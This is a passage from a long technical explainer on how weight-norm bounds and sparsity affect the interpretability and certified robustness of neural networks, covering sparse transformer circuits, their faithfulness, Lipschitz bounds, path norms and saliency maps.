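These approximations can sometimes handle trained networks. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who trained small networks on tasks such as MNIST by tracking means and covariances. The same paper by Wu and colleagues reports training a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network, using their estimates of the average error instead of samples. The network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because their guarantees do not cover partly trained networks.

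Even a successful version might not make a network understandable to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the goal as an explanation that an algorithm can use. Such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. It would make the network analysable in the sense that one could calculate facts about its average behaviour, including the chance of a rare failure.

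#### Cancellation instead of a cap

The networks that Wu and colleagues tested are far outside NN2Poly's limit. Each neuron has 256 weights with a standard deviation of 0.088, so the expected ℓ1 norm is about 18. If every input were 1 or −1 with a random sign, the pre-activation would typically be about 1.4 in size. It could reach 18 only if all 256 contributions had the same sign, which has a probability below one in 10⁷⁶. Moment tracking relies on positive and negative contributions cancelling. An ℓ1 bound covers the case where nothing cancels, so it is valid for any weights that training produces but far stricter than a random network needs.

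Their tests with tanh show what we lose by imposing the cap. The tanh networks also had ℓ1 norms of about 18, and roughly 9% of their pre-activations lay beyond 1.571, where the Taylor series of tanh at zero diverges. The results were still similar to those for ReLU.

For ReLU networks without biases, an ℓ1 cap on the hidden neurons would not help moment tracking, because the rescaling described earlier changes neither the function nor the relative error of the estimate. With tanh, a cap could help even after training, because weak signals keep the neurons nearly linear and a linear function of Gaussian inputs is still Gaussian. But moment tracking adds little for a network that is nearly linear throughout, since a linear model would describe it almost as well.

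## Sparse weights and readable circuits

Polynomials, kernels and moment tracking all replace a network's weights with another description, but one can also try to read the weights directly. This may be practical when each neuron depends on only a few others, but it is impractical when each depends on thousands. An ℓ1 bound guarantees that each neuron has a sparse substitute even if the trained weights are not sparse, though this substitute may not be useful.

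### From a small norm to few inputs

The proof uses random sampling and goes by the name of the mathematician Bernard Maurey. Take a neuron whose weights have an ℓ1 norm of W and whose inputs lie between −1 and 1, and treat the bias as a weight on a constant input of 1. Pick input i with probability |wᵢ|/W and record W·xᵢ, reversing the sign if the weight is negative. On average, the recorded value equals the pre-activation:

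$$\sum_i \frac{|w_i|}{W}\cdot W\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,x_i = \sum_i w_i x_i = u.$$

One pick gives a poor estimate, but every recorded value lies between −W and W, so the average of k independent picks has a typical error of at most W/√k. If the norm W is 1, the typical error with 100 picks is at most 0.1.

The same picks can be used for every example in a dataset. Averaged over all possible sets of k picks, the mean squared error on the data is at most W²/k, so at least one set does at least that well. A neuron with an ℓ1 norm of 1 and a million inputs can therefore be replaced by one that uses at most 100 of them, with a mean squared error of at most 0.01. An ℓ2 bound gives no such result, because a neuron with an ℓ2 norm of 1 and 10,000 equal weights has an ℓ1 norm of 100, and the formula would require a million picks to reach the same accuracy.

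An error of 0.1 can still be larger than the signal. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 weights of 0.0001 and its inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its pre-activation has a standard deviation of 0.006, while the error from 100 picks is about 0.06, so a substitute that always returned zero would be more accurate. No substitute that uses 100 of these inputs can capture more than 1% of the neuron's variation. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.25, the signal rises to 0.29 and the error falls to 0.05, so sampling works much better.

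The substitute also need not be unique. Two random samples of 100 inputs from 10,000 with equal weights would share only about one input on average. If both substitutes were accurate, neither list of inputs would be the only explanation of the neuron. The argument proves that a short description exists, but not that training will find it or that a person will be able to interpret its parts.

### Fixing the number of weights

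In work published in November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI imposed sparsity directly on transformers that they trained on Python code. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention layers carry information between tokens, and MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read from the residual stream and add their results to it.

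After every step of the AdamW optimiser, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. This leaves the surviving weights at full size. For the vector (0.8, 0.6, −0.2) from the earlier projection example, keeping two entries gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), whereas projection onto the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). A weight at zero still receives a gradient, so it can become nonzero again if its next update is large enough.

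Training starts with a dense model and usually lowers the number of nonzero weights steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Activations are also limited, and at most a quarter of them can be nonzero at each point where a layer reads, processes or writes information.

Their paper does not discuss an ℓ1 bound, but it gives a reason for fixing the number of nonzero weights: they could widen a model while holding that number exactly constant. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao adds a second reason, that exact zeros ensure features interact sparsely, with no "interference weights" (stray connections between unrelated features).

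An ℓ1 bound would offer neither advantage, because a matrix with thousands of tiny weights can satisfy it. In a transformer, normalisation layers could also undo much of the effect of shrinking the weights, so scaling down a dense matrix might be enough to meet the bound.

The team tested a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights. On a small language task, it gave a slightly higher loss than keeping only the largest weights, at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties also tended to set all the weights to zero, which stopped learning, so the team had to limit the penalty.

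### Finding and scoring a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They define a circuit's nodes as individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream, and its edges as the nonzero weights between these nodes. To find a circuit, they attach an on–off switch to every node and train the switches, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Training minimises a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the original training data. They look for the smallest circuit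 with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the tasks. When a sparse and a dense model had similar loss on the original training data, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Switching off only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits contain parts the model needs.

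#### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. An early MLP layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head looks for tokens with a strong first signal, so it attends to the opening mark.
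3. The head copies the second signal from that token to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The head's search signal, or query, seems to be almost constant. Fixing it at a constant value across the whole training distribution raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The two neurons and two attention channels in this mechanism have only 41 edges, including the nine in the circuit, so someone might be able to trace the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

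A second circuit determines whether the model closes one or two levels of a nested list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This suggests that a long list will dilute the average and make the model close one level when it should close two. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is better evidence that a circuit has been understood than a low edge count.

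The team chose these three tasks for detailed study because their circuits looked simple, so they are favourable cases. Each took about a day of researcher time. The short description of the bracket circuit covers the main channels, which have 283 edges, but leaves out other components with another 1,217.

### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because their nonzero weights are scattered, so they cannot efficiently use the graphics card circuits designed for dense blocks of numbers. On an H100, those circuits can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the others can perform only about 60 trillion. Many neurons also become inactive during training, which wastes capacity.

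For a fixed model size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss, because the nonzero weights had more possible positions and each neuron had fewer of them. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally produced larger circuits.

Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, still describes this as a challenge. When Gao and colleagues announced their results, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to larger circuits, such as one for a model's high-level goals. Such a circuit would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

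### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

The team does not expect anyone to train a leading model this way because of the cost, so they tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and trained these to match the dense model's predictions.

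To test the bridges, the researchers changed the signal in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but they cover only two tasks, and the researchers picked the signals by hand.

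Sparse and dense models also tend to have high loss on the same tokens. In a talk on this work, Gao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.93 between the per-token losses of sparse and dense models, compared with 0.94 for two dense models with different random seeds. However, two models can make similar errors for different reasons, so the correlation is only weak evidence that sparse and dense models use the same circuits.

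### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit may perform a task without working the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks involving pronouns. On a third task, predicting question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found several signs that the circuit search can produce misleading circuits.

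The clearest evidence that the search can build a new mechanism out of parts the model uses for something else came from a nonsense task. Given a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

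In other cases, a node had a different meaning in the circuit than in the full model. For example, one node responded to female names in the circuit and to male names in the full model.

Drori also ran the search 100 times on sentences with two people of opposite genders, in which the correct pronoun refers to the first person. A model can choose the pronoun by copying the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it cannot have relied on reversal. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that used reversal and failed on the same-gender sentences.

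Normalisation layers make such errors more likely. Removing nodes weakens the signals, and the next normalisation layer scales up what remains. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Some of the trouble may be specific to Drori's set-up. He set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this produced smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. A commenter who appears to be from the original team wrote that averages had generally given smaller circuits in their experiments. Another commenter proposed a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to remove, so the circuit would have to work whichever of them were removed.

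Drori regards these results as a criticism of the search, not of sparse training. The results make the 16-fold figure less certain, because the same search produced the circuits for both the sparse and the dense model, and its errors may be larger in one than in the other. The bracket prediction is more secure because the team confirmed it on the complete model.

#### Testing one weight at a time

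In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They remove a single MLP weight and record where the model's predictions change. A separate language model then writes short rules describing those places. To score a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns. They also test restoring it only where the rule does not apply, which should make little difference. A rule may cover at most half of the text, and it must also work on text that the rule-writing model has not seen.

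| Model | Share of weights that are zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | none | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparsity helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule, but most nonzero weights had none. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

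### Sparsity added later or elsewhere

Training a model with sparse weights takes a lot of compute. Pruning, which removes weights from a finished dense model, might give the same benefit with less. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and compared the circuits behind its decisions about 100 classes of object. To make the comparison fair, Zhang required every circuit to match its own model equally well and limited the distortion from normalisation.

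The pruned circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense ones, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models. They used slightly more nodes. Dense circuits used 15.0% of the nodes on average, and circuits in the four main pruned models used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

The 16-fold result also counts edges, so it may overstate how much simpler the circuits are. Removing weights lowers an edge count even if every task still needs the same nodes. Drori's replication partly addresses this concern, because he counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. Gao and colleagues' models also had to learn with few connections, while Zhang's learned with all of them before any were removed. Zhang's models kept far more of their weights, too. A high share of zeros is therefore not enough to simplify a network's decisions,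 and the training that produced the zeros may matter more.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite a dense model's weights while leaving its behaviour nearly unchanged. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that are both mostly zeros. This adds a layer of intermediate units, each connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs. Fitting A and B took less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed to train their replacements, and the resulting circuits needed fewer connections for the same performance.

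The method worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model far too large for sparse training. The team also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the much smaller GPT-2, but the errors accumulated, so they had to retrain the nonzero values. They score each circuit against the rewritten model, so its relevance to the original depends on how closely the two models agree.

Another option is to leave the weights dense and make the activations sparse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Guessing would score 0.5:

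| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Sparse activations | 0.866 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 0.605 |

The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for its prediction, and the median circuit had 12. These circuits include only MLP neurons, not the attention layers, which account for much of the mechanism in the quotation-mark example. They still show that readable neurons do not require sparse weights.

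Ordinary models may also be easier to read than people assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of existing language models give as sparse a description of computations as sparse autoencoders do, which are auxiliary networks trained to split activations into separate features. If this holds widely, part of the difficulty of reading dense models comes from the tools used to analyse them rather than from their weights.

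### Lasso networks for tabular data

In data with named columns, such as age or income, sparsity can make a network easier to understand without revealing its circuits. The lasso, a standard method in statistics, adds an ℓ1 penalty to a linear model so that some variables receive a coefficient of exactly zero. LassoNet, which Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends this to neural networks. It gives each variable j a direct linear connection to the output with weight θⱼ, and minimises

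$$L(\theta, W) + \lambda\|\theta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |W_{jh}| \le M|\theta_j| \text{ for every } h,$$

where Wⱼₕ is the variable's weight on neuron h in the first hidden layer. When θⱼ reaches zero, all of the variable's other connections must be zero too, so the whole network ignores it. Setting M to 0 gives the ordinary lasso.

The user learns which variables the network does not use, but the rest can still combine in complicated ways inside the hidden layers. The choice of variables can also be unstable. Ziyin and Wang tested spred on gene data, and if two genes in that data nearly always vary together, the penalty may keep either one, much as the sampling argument can produce different substitutes for the same neuron.

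Placing zeros throughout the network does not solve this. Even the network that Biswas made 81.7% sparse still has more than 90,000 connections between its hidden layers if the zeros are spread evenly, which is far too many for a person to follow. Biswas measured accuracy and sparsity but did not test whether anyone could understand the resulting network.

### Whether sparsity finds the right parts

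A more basic objection is that researchers do not know in advance what form an understandable network should take. The LessWrong forum dialogue *why not just train for interpretability* argues that a network trained on the real world will reflect the structure of that world, which researchers have to discover rather than guess. An ℓ1 norm is a convenient way to get something fairly sparse, but nothing guarantees that it will be "the right sparse thing". If the guess is wrong, the network will still be hard to understand, and researchers will have little indication of what to change.

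A researcher who worked on the sparse transformers replied that a rough guess can still help. Sparse autoencoders assume only that features are rarely active, yet their features seem closer to real concepts than neurons do. By also requiring sparse connections, the team found simple descriptions of some circuits that had previously needed a huge number of entangled features. On this view, researchers can add constraints gradually and keep those that make the model clearer.

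Another commenter warned that a weak constraint changes little and a strong one cripples the model, but thought that trial and error might still produce a method that makes a model more readable without crippling it. The same researcher thought that the figure of 100 to 1,000 times more compute was pessimistic, because the team had made little effort to improve efficiency, and that a readable model would be valuable even if it were far less capable than the best ones.

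A commenter who had spent several months making a DNA model easier to interpret gave an example that supports the objection. They had hoped to find one neuron for each of two known 22-letter patterns, but found groups of neurons that each responded to a single position in the pattern. The most useful tool was a chart of similarities between activations, and the commenter doubted that any obvious form of sparsity would have made the structure as clear.

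The bracket experiment counts against the strongest version of the objection, because a crude constraint led to a correct and surprising prediction. But that constraint fixed the number of nonzero weights, not their size. To test whether an ℓ1 bound can also lead to such predictions, one could train models to the same loss under each constraint and compare how well their circuits predict the full models' mistakes on new inputs.

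## Norm bounds and robustness to changed inputs

A small circuit can help someone predict where a network will fail, while a norm bound helps them predict how far the inputs can change before the network's decision could change. The proof reuses the inequality that limits pre-activations, but applies it to changes in the inputs.

### From bounded signals to a certificate

Suppose that each input xᵢ changes by some amount δᵢ no larger than ε. The bias cancels, so the neuron's pre-activation changes by

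$$|\Delta u| = |w_1\delta_1 + \dots + w_p\delta_p| \le \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_p|).$$

The two sides are equal when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, so the largest ℓ1 norm among a layer's neurons is the layer's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. If the activation functions have slope at most 1, the product of these constants is an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. If every hidden neuron also has an ℓ1 norm of at most 1, no activation in the last hidden layer can change by more than ε, however deep the network is.

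Let vₐ and v_b be the output weights for two classes, with class a ahead. Its lead can shrink by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of vₐ − v_b, so class a stays ahead as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\text{lead}}{\|v_a - v_b\|_1}.$$

If one class's score leads the other's by 2 and the difference between their output weights has an ℓ1 norm of 20, changing each input by less than 0.1 cannot swap the two classes. With more classes, the overall limit is the smallest of the limits for each rival. For data scaled to [−1, 1], a change of 0.1 is 5% of the range, or almost 13 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

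This certificate is at least as strong as the general rule that the lead must exceed 2Kε. If each class's output weights had an ℓ1 norm of 15, that rule would guarantee an unchanged prediction at a lead of 2 only for ε below 2/30, or about 0.067.

A network with capped hidden layers can still be sensitive to small input changes, because its output weights are not capped. In the earlier example of weak signals, the output weights needed an ℓ1 norm of between 30 and 300 to produce values with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the difference between two class scores had that standard deviation, a lead of 0.3 would guarantee the same prediction only when each input changed by less than 0.001 to 0.01, depending on the norm. Shrinking all the output weights would not help, because the lead would shrink by the same factor.

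A very strong certificate can also be a bad sign. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so three bounded sigmoid layers shrink any change by a factor of at least 64. With the same lead of 2 and norm of 20, the guarantee covers changes of up to 6.4 per input. The data only span a range of 2, so the network would choose class a over class b for every possible input.

### Why multiplying the layers overestimates

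The product of the layers' constants is valid but often far too large. A better limit is the path norm. To calculate it, one follows every path from an input to the output, multiplies the absolute values of the weights along it, and adds up the results. The table compares the product and the path norm with the true ℓ∞ constant of three small networks:

| Network | Product | Path norm | True constant |
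|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + 10·ReLU(0.1x₂) | 101 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ½ReLU(½x₁ + ½x₂) + ½ReLU(½x₁ − ½x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the product multiplies the largest incoming norm, 10, by an output norm of 10.1, even though the large output weight belongs to the other neuron. The path norm depends on which weights connect. In *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks*, Latorre, Rolland and colleagues (2020) prove that for one hidden layer the path norm is at least the Lipschitz constant and at most the product.

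The path norm cannot correct the overestimate in the middle row, which has a different cause. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product bound holds for any activation function with slopes between −1 and 1, but the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are never negative. In this network, the overall slope is the slope of one ReLU minus that of the other. If both slopes lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, which gives the correct constant.

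In the bottom row, no single change has the greatest possible effect on both neurons. Raising both inputs has the greatest effect on the first neuron but leaves the pre-activation of the second unchanged. Such overestimates can multiply with depth. If every pair of layers doubles the overestimate, ten layers multiply it by 32.

In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extend the path norm to ReLU networks with biases, pooling and skip connections, though not attention. For most of these networks, computing the path norm takes one forward pass with the absolute values of the weights, no biases and every input set to 1. They also show that rescaling the neurons in a plain layered ReLU network can make the product of the layers' norms equal the path norm.

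Fixing the ℓ1 norm of every hidden neuron's weights at 1 has the same effect, as do the shared norms in PSiLON Net, Biswas's design. NN2Poly's constraint allows a larger certificate, because its norm includes the bias, which does not affect sensitivity, and its software permits norms below 1. If the weights of every neuron in three hidden layers had an ℓ1 norm of 0.8, excluding the bias, the certificate in the example would rise from 0.1 to 0.195.

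In experiments by Latorre and colleagues, penalising the path norm gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than an ℓ1 penalty or a limit on each layer. Their update rule also sets some weights to exactly zero. If λ is the strength of the penalty multiplied by the step size, a neuron that still affects the output has at most 1/λ² nonzero incoming weights, or 100 when λ is 0.1.

The path norm still gives only a very weak learning guarantee. Gonon and colleagues used it to bound the gap between training and test performance for ResNet18 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The bound was about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the observed gap. Removing many of the network's weights reduced the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude.

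### Transformers with an enforced bound

The gap between a proven limit and actual behaviour becomes very large in transformers. Newhouse and five co-authors trained transformers whose Lipschitz bound held throughout training. They constrained a rescaled spectral norm, which measures signals by their root mean square (RMS), so their bounds do not give ℓ∞ certificates like those above.

The team compared seven ways to control this norm. Some, such as weight decay and dividing by the largest singular value, shrink the whole matrix. A new method, spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the large singular values. It replaces each singular value x by x − αx³ and then adds back α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while 0.1 barely changes. In a sweep of 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon achieved lower loss with a smaller bound than AdamW. Because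 Muon's updates are bounded in size, the cap can be made strong enough to cancel any growth.

A standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the team also had to change the architecture:

- They removed layer normalisation.
- They divided the attention scores by the vector length d instead of its square root.
- They replaced the simple addition of each layer's output to the residual stream, which can double the bound at every layer, with a weighted average.

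On Shakespeare's text, a small model with a bound below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline, although the team cautions that nobody may have tuned that baseline carefully. The results for models with 145 million parameters, which they trained on internet text, were less favourable:

| Limit on each matrix's norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
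|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |
| none, standard design | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |

The modified architecture diverged without a limit on the weights, so the constraint was also needed to keep training stable.

These bounds have changed between versions of the work. The abstract of Newhouse's May 2025 thesis, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, gives bounds of 4, 600 and 10²⁷⁴ for the same accuracies. The later figures of 2, 10 and 10²⁶⁴ also appear on the project's data page, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, by Newhouse, Hess and colleagues. The bound for the model with 21% accuracy fell by a factor of 60 with almost no change in accuracy. Better training or a tighter calculation could explain this.

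### Trade-off or loose bound?

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful guarantee. Even if the top score leads the second by 10, the bound rules out a different prediction only for input changes below about 10⁻²⁶³. The model may be far less sensitive than the bound allows.

Much of the number's size comes from how it is calculated. The limit for each attention layer depends on the largest activations that could reach it, which are themselves bounded by a product over the earlier layers. An overestimate in an early layer is therefore counted again at every later attention layer. The largest activation the team observed in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, and they conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a network with small activations can still respond sharply to a small change in its input.

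Gradients would provide a more direct check. An output's gradient lists its slope with respect to each input, and the gradient's norm at any example is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the largest such norm over a sample as a lower bound and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants as an upper bound. If the largest gradient norm in the 10²⁶⁴ model were about 100, most of the apparent loss of robustness from matching the baseline would probably come from the loose upper bound.

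On small tasks, lowering the bound need not reduce accuracy. Two networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 each classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more gradually. This is useful evidence because the networks fit the data equally well and the attacks tested their actual behaviour. However, the networks were trained with different optimisers as well as different constraints, and 45% is a low score on CIFAR-10.

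Limiting every matrix to a norm of 1 caused the drop to 21.2% on internet text. This does not prove that every function with a true constant of 10 predicts text badly, since a different network might compute a better one. As in the absolute-value example, limiting each ReLU layer to 1 can exclude functions whose own constant is 1. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* proves that a class of transformers with built-in Lipschitz limits can approximate any function in a suitably constrained space. The theorem does not establish that such a function predicts language well, or that training would find it.

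A Lipschitz bound is also less informative for text than for images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Suppose two tokens have unrelated embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them), each with an RMS norm of 1. The embeddings then differ by about 1.4, so even a Lipschitz constant of 10 allows the output to move by about 14 when one token replaces the other.

### What a guarantee costs an image classifier

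In image classification, norm bounds have reduced accuracy moderately. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues trained networks with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022). With two classes, the sign of the output gives the class, and its absolute value is a certified radius around the input within which the decision stays the same. For example, if the output is 0.5, no change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 can alter the decision.

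The certificate is exact only if the output changes as fast as the constant allows. The functions x − 0.3 and (x − 0.3)/10 both switch class at 0.3. At x = 0.8, the first certifies the full distance of 0.5 to the boundary, but the second certifies only 0.05. The training loss therefore falls as the gap between the average outputs for the two classes grows, and rises when examples are on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for separable classes, the ideal solution gives exact certificates.

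Layers with ordinary increasing activation functions could achieve this only if the network were linear, according to the earlier theorem on gradient norms. The researchers instead used GroupSort, which sorts the outputs of neurons in pairs. The larger of x and −x is |x|, so a network that sorts them can compute the absolute value with every layer norm at 1.

| Task | 1-Lipschitz network | Unconstrained network |
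|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 96% | 98% |
| ImageNet, same architecture | 67% | 75% |
| ImageNet, twice the parameters | 70% | not applicable |

Training took three to six times as long, but the finished networks needed about the same amount of computation to run. The figures in the table are ordinary accuracies. Certified accuracy is stricter, because it counts only the images that a network classifies correctly and whose classification is guaranteed not to change when the image is altered by up to a stated amount. A network with 67% ordinary accuracy could have much lower certified accuracy if, for many images, the correct class scores only slightly higher than the runner-up.

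The guarantee also depends on the norm used to measure input changes. Changing every input value of a 224 × 224 colour image by ε gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of 388ε. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 therefore covers changes of only up to about 0.0026 per value when all of them can change, although it covers a much larger change to a single pixel.

### Cleaner gradients

Robust networks also tend to have gradients that are easier for people to interpret. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. In ordinary image classifiers these maps often look like noise, but in the 1-Lipschitz networks of Serrurier and colleagues they concentrate on the object.

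A fidelity test of the maps replaces groups of pixels with noise or a fixed value and measures how closely the fall in the score correlates with the importance the map gives those pixels. On ImageNet, with noise as the replacement, the correlation was 0.240 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 for the unconstrained one. For cats and dogs, the figures were much closer, at 0.091 and 0.080. The constrained networks also did better on all four datasets in a stability test, which compares the maps for similar images.

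The improvement is consistent, but a correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the variation in the score unexplained. The networks also differed in their loss, activation functions and normalisation, so the Lipschitz limit may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Serrurier and colleagues then compared the maps with the image regions people had marked as important. Their networks' maps matched these regions more closely than those of over 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to agree with people. However, the researchers acknowledge that an explanation can make sense to people without reflecting the evidence the network used to make its prediction.

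#### Why some robust gradients are sparse

Adversarial training makes networks robust without a norm bound. At each step, it alters the training inputs to increase the loss, within a set budget, and then trains on the altered inputs. If each input can change by at most ε, the largest change in the output is approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1.$$

This is the inequality for a single neuron, with the network's gradient in place of the weights. Training against such attacks therefore acts much like an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, which favours gradients with many zero entries. If the attack is bounded in the ℓ2 norm instead, the penalty uses the gradient's ℓ2 norm, which does not favour zeros.

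*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the width grow, and the attack budget and weight decay shrink at matching rates, the best networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among such classifiers, this one minimises a combination of the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and a measure of complexity. The theorem covers a close relative of adversarial training and assumes that training finds a nearly optimal solution.

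Their experiments with ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet suggest that the effect extends to deeper networks. As the ℓ∞ budget grew, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradients fell and more entries dropped below a fixed threshold. Counting entries below a threshold can be misleading, though, because dividing the whole gradient by ten increases the count without making the gradient any more selective.

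Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem. For a gradient g with n entries, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

which is 0 when all the entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. Scaling the gradient does not change it. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget, but neither ℓ2 attacks nor weight decay increased it. This is the pattern that the theory predicts, and it means that ℓ2 robustness alone does not explain sparse maps.

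With small budgets, the networks had sparser gradients and roughly the same accuracy as ordinary ones. Larger budgets lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Lunk and colleagues measured robustness with a 20-step search for harmful changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Such a search can miss harmful changes, so these results are not certified accuracies.

Neither group capped each neuron's ℓ1 norm. Such a cap also limits the gradient's ℓ1 norm. If the hidden neurons' norms are at most 1, the gradient's norm is at most that of the output weights. But limiting the norm does not create zeros in the gradient, just as it does not create them in the weights.

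### What a gradient leaves out

The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz network can show how to change an input to alter its class, as well as which pixels matter. In the ideal solution that Serrurier and colleagues analyse, following the gradient leads to the nearest point on the decision boundary, and then towards an example of the other class. On simpler datasets, this produced recognisable changes, such as turning a handwritten 0 into a 5, but the changes were less clear on ImageNet. From the gradients of the cat-and-dog classifier, the researchers inferred that it relies mainly on eye colour and nose size.

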